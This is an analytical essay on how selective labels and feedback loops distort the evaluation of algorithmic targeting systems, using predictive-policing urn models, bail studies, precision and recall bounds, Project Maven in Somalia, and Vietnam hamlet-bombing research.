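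Pagan and colleagues simulated a website that recommends content and found that a feedback loop removed an error. The site at first underestimated how interested one group of users was, but it kept receiving accurate information about what they liked, and after 50,000 steps the error was gone. Users could show what they thought of each recommendation by clicking or not clicking, whereas a force that strikes a house has to investigate to learn who was inside.

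### Why lenders and employers often do too little

The same loop usually has the opposite effect in lending. Suppose a bank makes money on a group of borrowers if at least 80 percent repay, and 85 percent would. The bank tests the group by lending to ten of them. There is about an 18 percent chance that seven or fewer will repay. If the bank goes by that result, it stops lending to the group and gets no further data that could correct its mistake.

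A bank that is too optimistic about borrowers keeps lending and soon sees the defaults. As a result, only pessimistic errors last, and the bank ends up making too few loans. Hiring is similar, since an employer who wrongly turns someone down never sees the work she would have done.

*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* finds that a lender in this position should be more lenient at first, because early loans provide information as well as interest, and grow stricter as the data accumulate. If the lender values money now more than money later, it may still reach a point where the best policy is to stop lending for good, after which its estimate never changes. If it cares only about its average return over an unlimited future, it should always keep some chance of accepting another borrower.

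A targeting program could behave like the pessimistic bank. If the first few strikes it recommended on a certain kind of workshop destroyed nothing of military value, it might stop recommending them, and nobody would bomb the ones that did make weapons. The loop would then lead to too few strikes on that kind of target.

Two things that protect a bank from lending too much may be missing in war. A bank notices when a borrower doesn't repay, but a force may never learn that it killed the wrong man. The bank is also right to value a rejected loan at roughly zero, because it keeps its money. A force that values holding fire at zero may be ignoring that it could have captured the man, or that his cell would have broken up anyway.

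### The urn model

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) gives the fullest analysis of the loop, in a study of PredPol, a program that sends police to areas where it expects crime. PredPol adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks, in which each event makes others nearby more likely. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) relays the simple explanation that this works better for earthquakes because seismographs are everywhere and detect an earthquake wherever it happens, while police discover crime only where they go.

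In the model, one officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn contains red balls for past records of crime in A and black balls for those in B. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, goes to the matching area and returns the ball to the urn. He adds another ball of the same colour only if he finds a crime there. The area he didn't visit can't gain a ball that day.

If crime rates are equal, the officer should end up dividing his time equally between the areas, but the urn does not tend toward an equal split. Its long-run share of red balls depends on chance and on the balls it held at the start. If it began with one ball of each colour, every share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025), a textbook, plots five runs of the basic urn, in which every draw adds a ball, and the share hardly changes after about the first 100 draws. If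 the urn began with 80 red balls and 20 black ones because of past patrols, the share of red will on average stay at 80 percent, even though the areas are identical.

**Unequal crime rates.** Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B. Let n_A and n_B be the numbers of balls and r_A and r_B the two crime rates. The chance that the next new ball is for A is

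(n_A × r_A) / (n_A × r_A + n_B × r_B).

With 50 balls of each colour, A's chance of gaining the next ball is 47.6 percent, which would also be a fair share of the officer's time for A. But once A has fallen to 25 percent of the balls, that chance is only 23.3 percent. The chance is always lower than A's current share, so the share tends to keep shrinking. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run the officer goes only to B.

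B can take an extremely long time to take over the urn. If the urn starts with 50 balls of each colour and follows its average path, B doesn't reach 90 percent until the officer has added more than a trillion balls. With rates of 10 and 20 percent, it takes about 4,400. So when two areas are nearly alike, chance in the first few records is a more practical worry than a complete takeover.

A program that discards old data changes faster, because its urn holds fewer balls and each new one counts for more. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with estimates of drug crime in Oakland, California, giving each ball a 1 percent chance of disappearing each round. Over 1,000 simulated days, the program moved toward sending every patrol to the area with the most crime, although the crime rates justified sending only 57 percent there in one comparison and 61 percent in the other. The speed of change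 also depends on the algorithm. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) compared several in simulations of Baltimore, measuring how evenly each shared police among neighbourhoods. By that measure, an algorithm that maps the density of crimes over a long period changed most slowly in 75 percent of scenarios.

Crime reports from residents can add balls for either area, wherever the officer is, which reduces the error but doesn't remove it. In the Oakland simulation, the urn still settled on the wrong share when reported and discovered crimes had equal weight.

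The correction is to draw a second ball whenever the officer finds a crime, and to add the new ball only if the second is of the other colour. If 90 percent of the balls are for A, he visits A 90 percent of the time but discards 90 percent of the crimes he finds there. He visits B 10 percent of the time and discards only 10 percent of the crimes. The extra visits and extra discards cancel out, so the two colours grow in proportion to the true crime rates. Ensign and colleagues applied the same filter to the data going into PredPol, and its predictions then varied around the right proportions, with a lot of noise.

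### Two districts and one drone

Imagine a force with one drone and two districts, east and west, with the same number of fighters in each. Staff divide the drone's flying days between the districts in proportion to the confirmed strikes recorded in each so far. Because of an early tip, the east has 80 confirmed strikes and the west has 20. Over the next 100 days, the drone spends 80 days in the east and 20 in the west, and in both districts it finds a target on one day in five. The force records 16 more strikes in the east and four more in the west, so the east still looks four times as dangerous.

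The correction here is to divide strikes by days flown. Sixteen strikes in 80 days is the same rate as four in 20. But staff can do this only if they logged every flight, including those on days when the drone found nothing or analysts chose to hold. A file of strikes would contain 20 entries and no record of the 80 days without a strike.

The comparison with policing fails in several ways. Most importantly, the urn determines only where the officer goes, because he makes one visit a day whatever it contains. The model can explain why a force keeps returning to the east, but not why it would strike more often overall. For that, the program must also overrate striking compared with holding, which depends on the value that designers give to a hold. A drone can also watch a district for weeks without anyone firing, so a force can learn about the west without bombing it.

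Crime rates in the model never change, but fighters react. Pagan and colleagues describe another model, in which incidents increase at sites that nobody inspects and decrease at sites that inspectors visit often. If fighters leave the east because of the drone, it will stop finding targets there and staff may send it west, which would weaken the loop. If strikes in the east help the fighters recruit, the drone will find more targets there and the loop will strengthen. In Vietnam, a computer-generated score helped direct American bombing, and the bombing then affected later scores.

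The model also assumes that the officer recognises a crime when he sees one. Suppose the west has no fighters at all, but analysts there mistake farmers for fighters and strike as often per day of flying as analysts in the other district, and the force records everyone it kills as an enemy. The two districts then have the same recorded success rate. The urn behaves as it does with equal crime rates, and where the drone goes depends on early luck. The correction would then divide the flights equally between a district full of fighters and a district of farmers. Ensign and colleagues warn that their solution might not work if recorded crime doesn't follow true crime.

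### Which way the tilt goes

Let s be the true value of striking a target and h the true value of holding, measured on the same scale. The program's figures for them are s + e and h + f, where e and f are its errors. It recommends a strike when s + e is greater than h + f, which is the same as

s − h > f − e.

With no errors, the program would recommend a strike whenever s was greater than h. The errors tilt it toward striking if e is greater than f, and away if f is greater than e. They change the recommendation only when they outweigh the true difference between the options. A program with large errors might still be right about a crew that is about to fire on a town, because the true difference there is large.

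The program's recommendations tilt toward striking if it values strikes correctly or too highly and its designers have undervalued holding. Designers undervalue holding if they score it as zero on a scale where strikes can't score below zero. Leaving holding out of the options has the same effect, because the program can then never recommend it. Feedback makes the tilt worse if commanders accept the recommendations and the force fails to notice its mistakes, because each wrong strike then counts as a success and e grows.

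Missing outcomes push recommendations away from striking if designers count every target that was not struck as a civilian, or assume that waiting is always safe. The same happens with any kind of target that the program has abandoned after a few unlucky results, as long as nobody strikes such targets for other reasons.

In many cases, missing outcomes could push recommendations either way. If a program overestimates the chance that people are fighters and its designers overestimate the safety of waiting, e and f are both positive, and the direction depends on which is larger. A force can reduce its uncertainty about e by investigating its strikes more carefully, but however many strikes it carries out, it can't estimate f without evidence about what happens when it waits. The direction can also differ within one program, which might recommend strikes on men with prepaid phones too readily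 and strikes on workshops too slowly.

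## What strike records alone can show about a system

A force may have little besides records of past strikes to check its targeting software against. Those records can give a good estimate of how often its strikes hit the right people. But they contain almost no evidence about how many real targets the force missed, and adding more strikes chosen in the same way does not help.

### Precision and recall

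In the invented list of 1,000 look-alike nominations, 360 of the 400 people struck were fighters, so the precision of the strikes was 90 percent. This calculation does not use the 600 holds, so their missing labels do not affect it.

Recall is the share of all the fighters on the list whom the force struck:

recall = fighters struck / (fighters struck + fighters held).

The force knows that 360 of the 400 people it struck were fighters. Of the 600 people on the list it did not strike, anywhere from 0 to 600 could have been fighters. If all 600 were civilians, the list of 1,000 contained 360 fighters, or 36 percent, and the force struck every one of them, so recall was 100 percent. If all 600 were fighters, the list contained 960, or 96 percent, and recall was 360 / 960, or 37.5 percent.

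These are bounds, the lowest and highest values compatible with the data. In the example, the true share of fighters is 54 percent and the true recall is 67 percent, but the strike files contain no evidence favoring these values over any others in the range.

The bounds on the share of fighters are 60 points apart because the force held 60 percent of its nominations, and anywhere from none to all of those people could have been fighters. The range would still be 60 points if the force had made a million nominations and held the same share. To narrow it, the force needs labels for some of its holds or an assumption about them. Even then, its recall would cover only people on the list, because a fighter nobody nominated appears in neither file.

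Assumptions help only if they are fairly strong. Suppose the force assumes that its analysts did no worse than chance, so that fighters made up no larger a share of the people it did not strike than of those it did. The 600 people not struck then include at most 540 fighters, and recall is at least 360 / 900, or 40 percent, only slightly above the minimum of 37.5 percent without the assumption. If the force assumes that at most half of the 600 were fighters, recall is at least about 55 percent. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy's framework for bail and lending produces bounds in this way, from stated limits on how much the unlabelled cases can differ from the labelled ones. These bounds hold only under their assumptions, so the two should be reported together.

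Measuring precision requires sound labels, and the available labels for Somalia differ widely. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that declared or likely US actions since 2007 killed between 91 and 167 civilians, while US forces had confirmed five civilian deaths. It also lists between 3,192 and 4,877 militants reportedly killed. If all of these were militants, civilians made up less than 0.2 percent of the dead by the American count and 2 to 5 percent by Airwars' count. If some were civilians, both percentages are too low.

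According to The Nation's *Death From Above*, Amnesty International's field researchers found credible evidence of 14 civilian deaths in five strikes, at a time when US Africa Command was claiming none. Amnesty could investigate only Lower Shabelle, near the capital, so these figures can't be scaled up to the whole campaign.

### A program that disagrees with the analysts

The 90 percent is the precision of the strikes the force took. A new program's precision is harder to establish because the program may recommend striking people the force did not strike.

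Suppose a supplier offers a program that uses intercepted calls to distinguish between nominations that previously looked alike. It recommends 450 of the 1,000. The force struck 300 of those, of whom 279 were fighters, and did not strike the other 150. The supplier might report 279 out of 300, or 93 percent. But the program's precision is 279 / 450, or 62 percent, if the other 150 were all civilians, and 95 percent if they were all fighters. Its recall could be anywhere from 34 to 84 percent. The reported check on Lavender avoided this problem by sampling from everyone Lavender had picked.

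Strike records can sometimes show which of two programs makes fewer mistakes, even when each program's total is very uncertain. Suppose an old program is wrong about 90 of the 400 people struck, and a new one is wrong about 20. If nothing is known about the 600 people not struck, the new program's total could be anywhere from 20 to 620 and the old one's from 90 to 690. But suppose the two programs agree about 550 of those 600 people. Where they agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so the new program can make at most 50 more mistakes than the old one among people not struck. It makes 70 fewer among those struck, so it makes at least 20 fewer overall.

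The two programs agree on 550 of the 600 people, so they share any mistakes there. On the other 50, exactly one program is right about each person, so the old program can make at most 50 fewer mistakes than the new one. The new program made 70 fewer mistakes on the strikes, so it makes at least 20 fewer overall, regardless of who the 600 people were.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* has the same central principle, that any guess about the missing labels must apply equally to every program being compared. Its October 2026 draft provides a test for two groups, which in targeting might be the residents of two districts. Without assuming anything about why labels are missing, the test checks whether another program could improve accuracy for the groups or treat them more equally without getting worse in any of these respects. If the existing program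 fails, the method constructs a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less equal, whatever the missing labels are.

That result holds only for particular measures of accuracy and equality. The paper measures accuracy by the share of wrong answers, which treats missing a fighter and killing a civilian as equal mistakes. No armed force should accept that. The paper measures equality by the difference in how often the program picks people from each group. Missing labels can't affect this measure, because it depends only on the program's choices. The paper is also a preliminary draft, and its software and applications to real data are still to come.

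For other measures, the paper gets exact answers by assuming that labelled and unlabelled cases with the same recorded facts do not differ. It then gives a labelled case more weight the less likely it was to receive a label. The force struck 40 percent of the look-alike nominations, so each strike would count 2.5 times. This would work well if strikes had depended only on fog, since 216 fighters × 2.5 is 540, the true total. But the analysts relied on unrecorded video, so the weighting would turn their 360 fighters into 900 and give a recall of 40 percent instead of 67.

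### Contraction

Decision-makers differ in how readily they act, and *The Selective Labels Problem* uses those differences to test a program without guessing missing labels. The method is called contraction because it starts with the largest set of labelled decisions and shrinks it.

Suppose several units work at one headquarters and a duty rota determines which unit receives each nomination. Each unit handles 200 nominations. In this example, an error is a strike on a civilian.

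1. Find the unit that strikes most often. Unit A struck 120 of its 200 nominations, and 24 of those strikes were errors.
2. Have the program score the 120 cases, using only what was on file before each strike. The program must not have trained on them.
3. Choose a stricter unit for comparison. Unit B struck 80 of its 200 nominations and made 14 errors.
4. Remove the 40 of Unit A's strikes that the program rates weakest, which leaves 80, the same number as Unit B's.
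5. Count the errors that remain. If 18 of the 24 were among the 40 removed, six are left.

With the program's help, Unit A would have made six errors in 80 strikes, compared with 14 in 80 for Unit B. Unit A's precision would have risen from 80 percent to 92.5 percent. All 80 of those strikes happened and have labels.

Of the 40 strikes the program removed, 22 had hit fighters. Unit A struck 96 fighters, so the program would have kept 74 of them, or 77 percent. This is a kind of recall, but it is measured only against the fighters Unit A struck. Unit A's own recall could be anywhere from 55 to 100 percent, because nobody knows how many of the 80 people it did not strike were fighters.

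Contraction can't test a program that would strike more often than Unit A. If a program recommended 140 strikes, at least 20 would be on people Unit A did not strike, and those people have no labels. The method can therefore support a claim that a force could have struck fewer people with fewer mistakes, but not that the software finds targets everyone else has missed, which a supplier is more likely to advertise.

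A program that strikes fewer people than Unit A may still strike some whom Unit A held. In the example, Unit A chose 120 people first and the program then removed 40. If the program had chosen its own 80 from the full 200, it might have picked 65 people whom Unit A struck and 15 whom Unit A held. With four known errors among the 65 and anywhere from none to 15 among the rest, the total would be between four and 19. Unit B's 14 errors fall inside that range, so the program working alone might do better or worse than Unit B.

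The comparison between units is fair only if they received similar nominations. Suppose Unit A works in nearly empty desert and Unit B in a crowded town, where fighters live next door to civilians. Unit B's 14 errors may then reflect the town, and the program might have done no better there. A rota that sends each new case to whoever is on shift would make the nominations comparable, unless commanders override it by sending the most doubtful cases to their most trusted analysts.

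Analysts can check whether the recorded facts look similar across units, but this won't reveal differences nobody recorded. The units also need to investigate strikes to the same standard. If Unit A's investigators enter every unidentified body as an enemy, some of its 24 errors will disappear from the records, along with much of the evidence about which strikes the program should have removed.

The small number of strikes also makes the error rates uncertain. With six errors in 80 strikes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 15 percent. The plausible range for Unit B is about 11 to 27 percent, which overlaps the first.

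Contraction is also less informative in targeting than in bail, because the six errors are only about status and don't show whether the 22 dropped strikes on fighters would have prevented any attacks.

### The New York bail results

The best-known study of this kind is Kleinberg and colleagues' New York study, published in final form in 2018. To compare judges fairly, the team grouped cases by borough, courthouse, year, month and day of the week, and kept only groups with at least five judges. This left 577 groups, averaging about 13 judges and 909 cases each.

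Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, stricter judges jailed an extra 13 percent of defendants and reduced failures to appear by 18.7 percent. If they had jailed people in order of the program's predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction by jailing an extra 6.3 percent, or a 32.9 percent reduction by jailing the same extra 13 percent. These estimates start from people whom lenient judges released, so the outcomes are known.

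The stricter judges did worse than the program because they didn't simply jail the next most dangerous people. The second most lenient fifth of judges could have made all their additional detentions from the riskiest 12 percent of defendants, but only a third came from that group.

The study's best-known estimates were larger: the program could cut failures to appear by about 25 percent without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by about 42 percent without increasing failures. Both estimates involve releasing some defendants whom judges had jailed, so there is no record of whether those defendants would have appeared in court. The team filled in the missing outcomes using released defendants with similar records. It found qualitatively similar results under fairly extreme assumptions about what judges might have seen that was not in the files, but the estimates still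 depend on an assumption that the comparison with lenient judges avoids.

A supplier that claims its program would hit more fighters with the same number of strikes is making the second sort of claim, so it has to know something about people the force did not strike. It must also choose what to compare the program with. New York's judges already saw a recommendation based on a six-item checklist, so the study compared its program with judges who had some help. A test of new targeting software would have to compare it with commanders who already use Maven or something like it.

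### Comparing many units

Contraction uses one unit's labels, but the other units' strikes also contain information. If a rota distributes nominations at random, each unit's 200 nominations should include about the same number of fighters, so one unit's findings limit what could be true of the others. Suppose there is also a Unit C, which strikes fairly often and makes many mistakes.

| Unit | Strikes | Fighters struck | Civilians struck | Held | Possible fighters among the 200 |
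|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 96 | 24 | 80 | 96 to 176 |
| B | 80 | 66 | 14 | 120 | 66 to 186 |
| C | 100 | 60 | 40 | 100 | 60 to 160 |
| *All three together* | | | | | 96 to 160 |

The lowest possible number of fighters on a list comes from Unit A, which struck 96. The highest comes from Unit C, which killed 40 civilians, so its list contained at least that many. Together these limits put the share of fighters between 48 and 80 percent. Unit B's own files place its recall between 35 and 100 percent, and adding the other units' results narrows that range to 41 to 69 percent. A force can therefore learn something about recall from strikes alone, but only if the units' nominations are comparable, and here part of that knowledge comes from Unit C's mistaken killing of civilians. With numbers this small, chance differences between the lists would widen the ranges somewhat.

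Estimating the share of fighters on the whole list by extending the trend across units requires assuming that the units differ only in how readily they strike. Unit B struck 40 percent of its nominations with a precision of 82.5 percent, and Unit A struck 60 percent with a precision of 80 percent. A straight line through these two points gives a precision of 75 percent for a unit that struck everyone, which would mean that three quarters of the people on the list are fighters. But Unit C struck 50 percent with a precision of 60 percent, far below the line, because its analysts were worse at recognising fighters. With many units, a researcher could allow for differences in skill, but the estimate for a unit that strikes everyone would still depend on extending a curve beyond the observed strike rates.

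Comparisons between units can also show whether people improve on a program when they overrule it. Suppose Unit B saw the program's scores and often ignored them. It made 14 errors in 80 strikes, while contraction gives six errors for the program's selection from Unit A's strikes. If the nominations were comparable, Unit B's analysts were probably not seeing anything useful that was missing from the data. If the numbers were reversed, their overrides would be worth studying and perhaps adding to the data.

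### Holds on which analysts agree

None of these methods works for people no unit ever strikes. Weighting fails because it divides by the chance of a strike, which is zero. For such cases, De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling in missing labels where experts consistently agree.

A force could train a second program to predict whether its analysts will strike someone. If a person was not struck and the program predicts with near certainty that no analyst would strike them, engineers would label that person "civilian". They would leave everyone else who was not struck unlabeled.

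Suppose the second program finds that analysts agree about 350 of the 600 held people in the main example. If all 350 are civilians, the status of only 250 people remains unknown. The share of fighters on the list then lies between 36 and 61 percent, and recall between 59 and 100 percent. These ranges are much narrower than before and still contain the true values of 54 and 67 percent.

If engineers relax the standard and count 450 people as agreed civilians, the ranges shrink to 36–51 percent for the share of fighters and 71–100 percent for recall. Neither range now contains the true value. The 600 people held included 180 fighters, and only 150 people are left in the unknown group, so at least 30 fighters must have been labelled as civilians, a mistake that nothing in the strike files would reveal.

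Analysts can agree on a wrong label if they share a bias. For example, they may all assume that fighters in the district drive pickup trucks and never motorcycles. They would then agree that every man with a motorcycle is not a fighter, and their agreement would make the label look more reliable. Agreement is most informative when analysts reach it independently. Ten analysts who trained on the same course and saw the same software score before answering may provide little more information than one.

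Targeting calls for further caution because analysts can agree on a hold without agreeing that the target is a civilian. They might all refuse to strike a man in a hospital ward even if they are quite sure he is a fighter. They might also hold because the compound is too close to a school, or because the commander has run out of aircraft. An engineer who treats all these holds as negative labels would teach the program that fighters in hospitals are civilians. Consistent holds are useful evidence about status only when the analysts held because they doubted that the person was a fighter, and a click on "reject" doesn't record the reason. A force can test the assumption that agreed holds indicate civilians by following up some of them.

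### Somalia before and after Maven

None of these comparisons is possible with the public records of US strikes, which don't identify the unit, the nominations it turned down, or the software it used, so researchers have had to compare one period with another. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), published with Airwars and The Intercept, does this for Somalia, where Maven's image-recognition software arrived in December 2017.

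Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises a comparison of Airwars' records of strikes attributed to US forces in the two years before Maven's arrival and the two years after.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
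| *Minimum deaths per strike* | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The last row follows from the first two. If the average number of civilians killed per strike had not changed, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. So of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 correspond to the larger number of strikes and about 19 to more deaths per strike. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for more of the additional deaths than any change in the accuracy of each strike.

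The change in the share of harmful strikes could also be due to chance. About nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) were harmful in one period, and about 31 of 153 (one in five) in the other. If the underlying rate had been the same in both periods, a gap at least that large would still occur more than a quarter of the time.

Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Bot Mutiny reports all of these changes from the original article, which acknowledges that factors besides Maven contributed.

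Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each. The looser rules also began before December 2017, so the "before" period includes some strikes under them. A month-by-month count might show whether the rise began with the rules or with the software, though some months would have very few strikes.

Strike records leave some uncertainty about the strikes themselves. The Intercept (2020) reported that Airwars' database contained 204 US attacks since 2007 that the military had acknowledged, or 280 counting alleged ones. It also contained 61 events in which US action had allegedly harmed civilians. Of these, 31 had been either confirmed by US Africa Command or rated "fair" by Airwars, which requires at least two credible sources.

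New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that Airwars' broad criteria may attribute other forces' strikes to the United States. The warning concerns the 2023 data and isn't evidence of an error in the years around Maven's arrival. But if 30 of the 153 later strikes were not American and harmed nobody, excluding them would raise the harmful share from about one in five to about one in four.

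The figures show no obvious fall in reported civilian harm after Maven arrived. Shabibi writes that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that the software reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and these records support that statement. They don't show that Maven increased harm. The looser rules alone might have raised the minimum number of deaths from 25 to 100, with Maven preventing 21, or to 60, with Maven adding 19. Either way, the minimum would be 79.

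To learn more about Maven's part, researchers would first need to know which strikes it aided. The Pentagon rarely discloses this, and the original article calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across a large enough sample. According to Airwars, Central Command made the first public statement linking Maven to individual strikes in February 2024, more than four years after the end of the Somali comparison. That statement concerned strikes in Iraq and Syria.

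Without that information, the bounds are very wide. Suppose Maven had aided 50 (an invented number) of the 153 later strikes, and that 31 of the 153 harmed civilians. The published totals would be the same whether all 31 harmful strikes were among the 50 or none were, so the share of Maven-aided strikes that harmed civilians could be anywhere from 0 to 62 percent. For the other 103 strikes, it could be anywhere from 0 to 30 percent.

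Accuracy figures for the software don't fill this gap. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* puts the accuracy of the first generation of models below 30 percent in new terrain. Bot Mutiny adds that it was at times below 10 percent, and that the original article doesn't apply either number to Somalia. "Accuracy" can also mean different things. A model that finds only three of every ten vehicles has low recall, but the people watching the screen may find the rest. If seven of every ten objects it marks aren't vehicles, it has low precision, and a crew may go after the wrong thing. Both measures differ from the precision of strikes, because people choose which detections to act on.

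A stronger design would include a place that had the same rule changes but not the software. Iraq and Syria can't be used for this comparison, because Maven arrived there in the same month. Researchers could also compare strikes made with and without Maven's help under one command in the same months, provided that officers didn't use the software mainly for their hardest cases. That would at least test a Palantir spokesperson's claim, quoted in Bot Mutiny, that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. But even a full list of the strikes that Maven aided would leave out every place that it flagged but commanders didn't strike, so researchers couldn't calculate Maven's recall from it.

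## Evidence about places and people that were not struck

Because decisions to hold fire are rarely random, comparing struck and unstruck places can mislead. Researchers can avoid this problem when something unrelated to the enemy, such as a rounding rule or the weather, helps determine where the bombs fall. Economists call this a natural experiment. The places spared by chance show roughly what would have happened at the struck places without the bombing.

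The strongest evidence of this kind comes from the Vietnam War, because officials surveyed hamlets whether or not anyone had bombed them. Less such evidence exists for American drone strikes in Pakistan, and studies differ on whether those strikes reduced violence.

### Hamlet scores in Vietnam

*Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) studies American bombing in South Vietnam during the last years of US involvement. The US and South Vietnamese governments regularly surveyed the countryside through the Hamlet Evaluation System. From July 1969, American district advisers and local officials answered 169 questions about the security, politics and economy of each hamlet. A mainframe computer combined most of the answers into a security score from 1 (grade E, very insecure) to 5 (grade A, very secure). Planners who assigned bombing missions in advance considered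 the score along with other factors, such as enemy movements, so the Hamlet Evaluation System was an early decision-support system.

The computer divided the questions among 19 topics. For each topic, it began by treating the five grades as equally likely, then adjusted their probabilities to fit the answers, using Bayes's rule. Take an invented question about whether anyone saw armed guerrillas that month. Suppose the answer is "no" in 90 percent of months in A hamlets, 80 percent in B, 50 percent in C, 30 percent in D and 10 percent in E. After a "no", the probability that the hamlet is an A is

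0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 35 percent.

The same sum gives 31 percent for B, 19 for C, 12 for D and 4 for E. Weighting the points for each grade by these probabilities gives a score of 3.8, which the computer would round to 4, or B.

For at least one topic, the real probabilities came from a questionnaire sent to officers in the field. The officers' answers varied widely, so staff threw out the most extreme ones and averaged the rest. This made the exact point at which a hamlet changed grade fairly arbitrary.

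The computer rounded all 19 topic scores and combined them, two or three at a time, into the overall score. In a simplified version with two topics, a hamlet that scored 4.7 and 4.50 would get two fives and an overall A, while one that scored 4.7 and 4.49 would get a five and a four, and an overall B. Planners saw only the final grade, so they couldn't tell that the two hamlets had nearly identical scores.

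### Why hamlets near a threshold are comparable

The computer never printed or saved the unrounded scores. Dell and Querubin rebuilt them from old data tapes and from uncatalogued papers that listed the probabilities. They compared hamlets just below a threshold with hamlets just above one. Their main sample had about 12,200 hamlets, each counted once, when it first came near a threshold.

In the quarter after the computer issued a score, the share of months with air or artillery fire near homes was 5.4 percentage points higher in hamlets just below a threshold than in hamlets just above it. The average share was 28 percent. At the threshold between A and B, for example, the monthly chance of a strike was about 5 percent for the lowest-scoring A hamlets and 10 percent for the highest-scoring B hamlets.

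The comparison would fail if advisers had moved particular hamlets across a line. They could hardly have done this, because they never saw the unrounded scores and didn't know the secret probabilities. It would also fail if hamlets just below the line had already been more dangerous. The researchers checked Viet Cong attacks on troops back to 1964 and found no difference between hamlets just above and just below the line. They also compared dozens of other characteristics. A few differed, such as the supply of food other than rice, but only about as many as would be expected by chance.

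A 1969 pilot provided a further test, because the computer calculated scores that year but planners did not receive them. If the thresholds had marked some real difference that planners could see by other means, hamlets just below them should have had more bombing in 1969 too. They had slightly less, a difference well within chance, and the extra bombing appeared only once planners received the grades.

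The same hamlets might also have received soldiers or aid because of their grade, in which case the bombing alone couldn't explain what followed. The researchers found no immediate difference in ground operations, naval attacks, local militias or development teams.

### What bombing did to the hamlets

Hamlets on the two sides of a line differed only slightly in how much fire they received, so the researchers had to scale up the difference in what followed:

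effect of bombing = (outcome just below − outcome just above) / (bombing just below − bombing just above).

Bombing here means the share of months with strikes near homes, from 0 for never to 1 for every month. Between the first score and the American withdrawal, this share was 4.4 percentage points higher in hamlets just below a scoring cutoff than in those just above it. The published estimates imply that the hamlets just below also had an active Viet Cong guerrilla squad about 4.53 percentage points more often. Dividing 4.53 by 4.4 gives 1.03, the estimated effect of going from no bombing to strikes every month. At the average bombing level of 0.26, the estimated effect is 1.03 × 0.26, or a rise of 27 percentage points in how often a hamlet had an active squad.

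| Outcome | Average | Change from no bombing to average bombing, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Active guerrilla squad in the village | 38% | +27 |
| Armed Viet Cong present in the hamlet | 19% | +15 |
| Viet Cong political branch active | 25% | +25 |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians | 16% | +9 |
| Local government collects taxes | 70% | −25 |
| Access to a primary school | 88% | −16 |
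| Households active in non-communist civic groups | 29% | −13 |

The size of these effects is uncertain. A conventional 95 percent range for the guerrilla squads runs from about 5 to 49 points, and the range for attacks just includes zero. But the effects on nearly all the outcomes are in the same direction. The result for the squads matters most because they consisted of part-time fighters from the village itself, so fighters moving in from elsewhere would not have raised that figure.

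Advisers who wanted more air support could have exaggerated the danger in bombed hamlets. In separate opinion surveys run by South Vietnamese interviewers, people in hamlets just below the thresholds also reported more Viet Cong terrorism and had a lower opinion of the police. South Vietnamese officials continued the hamlet survey for a year after the Americans left, and the estimated effect on security didn't change detectably.

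Officials collected no survey data from hamlets that the Viet Cong controlled, which made up about 3 percent of the monthly observations. If bombing pushed some hamlets under Viet Cong control, the survey would be missing the worst results, which would probably make bombing look less harmful than it was.

These results describe hamlets and their surroundings, not individual targets. They compare hamlets that were bombed more with hamlets that were bombed less, and the war continued around both groups. Friendly ground troops operated near about half the hamlets in the next quarter.

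Dell and Querubin also point out that their estimates apply to places that planners bombed because of a low grade. Planners with detailed intelligence about an important target would have bombed it whatever the grade, so such strikes don't affect the results. Half of the bombs dropped by the F-105, a common bomber, landed more than 447 feet from the target. A strike today on one house, based on days of video, could have quite different consequences.

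### How bombing lowered the next score

The hamlet program also had a feedback loop. Bombing made a hamlet less secure, the next survey recorded this, and the hamlet's lower score made further bombing more likely. Suppose two almost identical hamlets are near the line between B and C, and rounding gives one a B and the other a C. The hamlet with the C has about a 30 percent chance of a strike in a given month, compared with 25 percent for its neighbour. If the strikes bring in recruits for the guerrillas, it may drop toward a D, where the monthly chance is around 50 percent, and end up much less secure than its neighbour.

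In the urn model of policing, records diverged even though crime rates stayed the same, whereas in Vietnam the danger itself changed. The program measured a hamlet's condition, but its calculation did not compare what happened after bombing with what happened without it. A planner who checked the program against later surveys might have concluded that it was working well, since hamlets with low scores did tend to have more guerrillas.

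This case matters for the selective labels problem because the labels were nearly complete. Officials surveyed bombed and unbombed hamlets with the same questions. The survey contained the evidence that bombing backfired, but the loop continued, and Dell and Querubin published the comparison more than 40 years later. Recording what happens after a decision not to strike makes such a comparison possible, but someone still has to analyze the records.

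### Firepower and its alternatives

The same researchers compared two ways of fighting. US Marines commanded the northernmost military region of South Vietnam, and the Army commanded the region just south of it. The Marines put small units in villages to work with local forces, and built schools and clinics. The Army relied on heavy firepower and large raids to find and destroy the enemy.

Near the boundary, hamlets on the Marine side were much less likely to contain armed Viet Cong, and the Viet Cong attacked them less. They also had better schooling and health care. The activity of the Viet Cong's political branch did not clearly differ between the two sides. In a wider area around the boundary, people on the Marine side were 16 percentage points more likely to report liking Americans.

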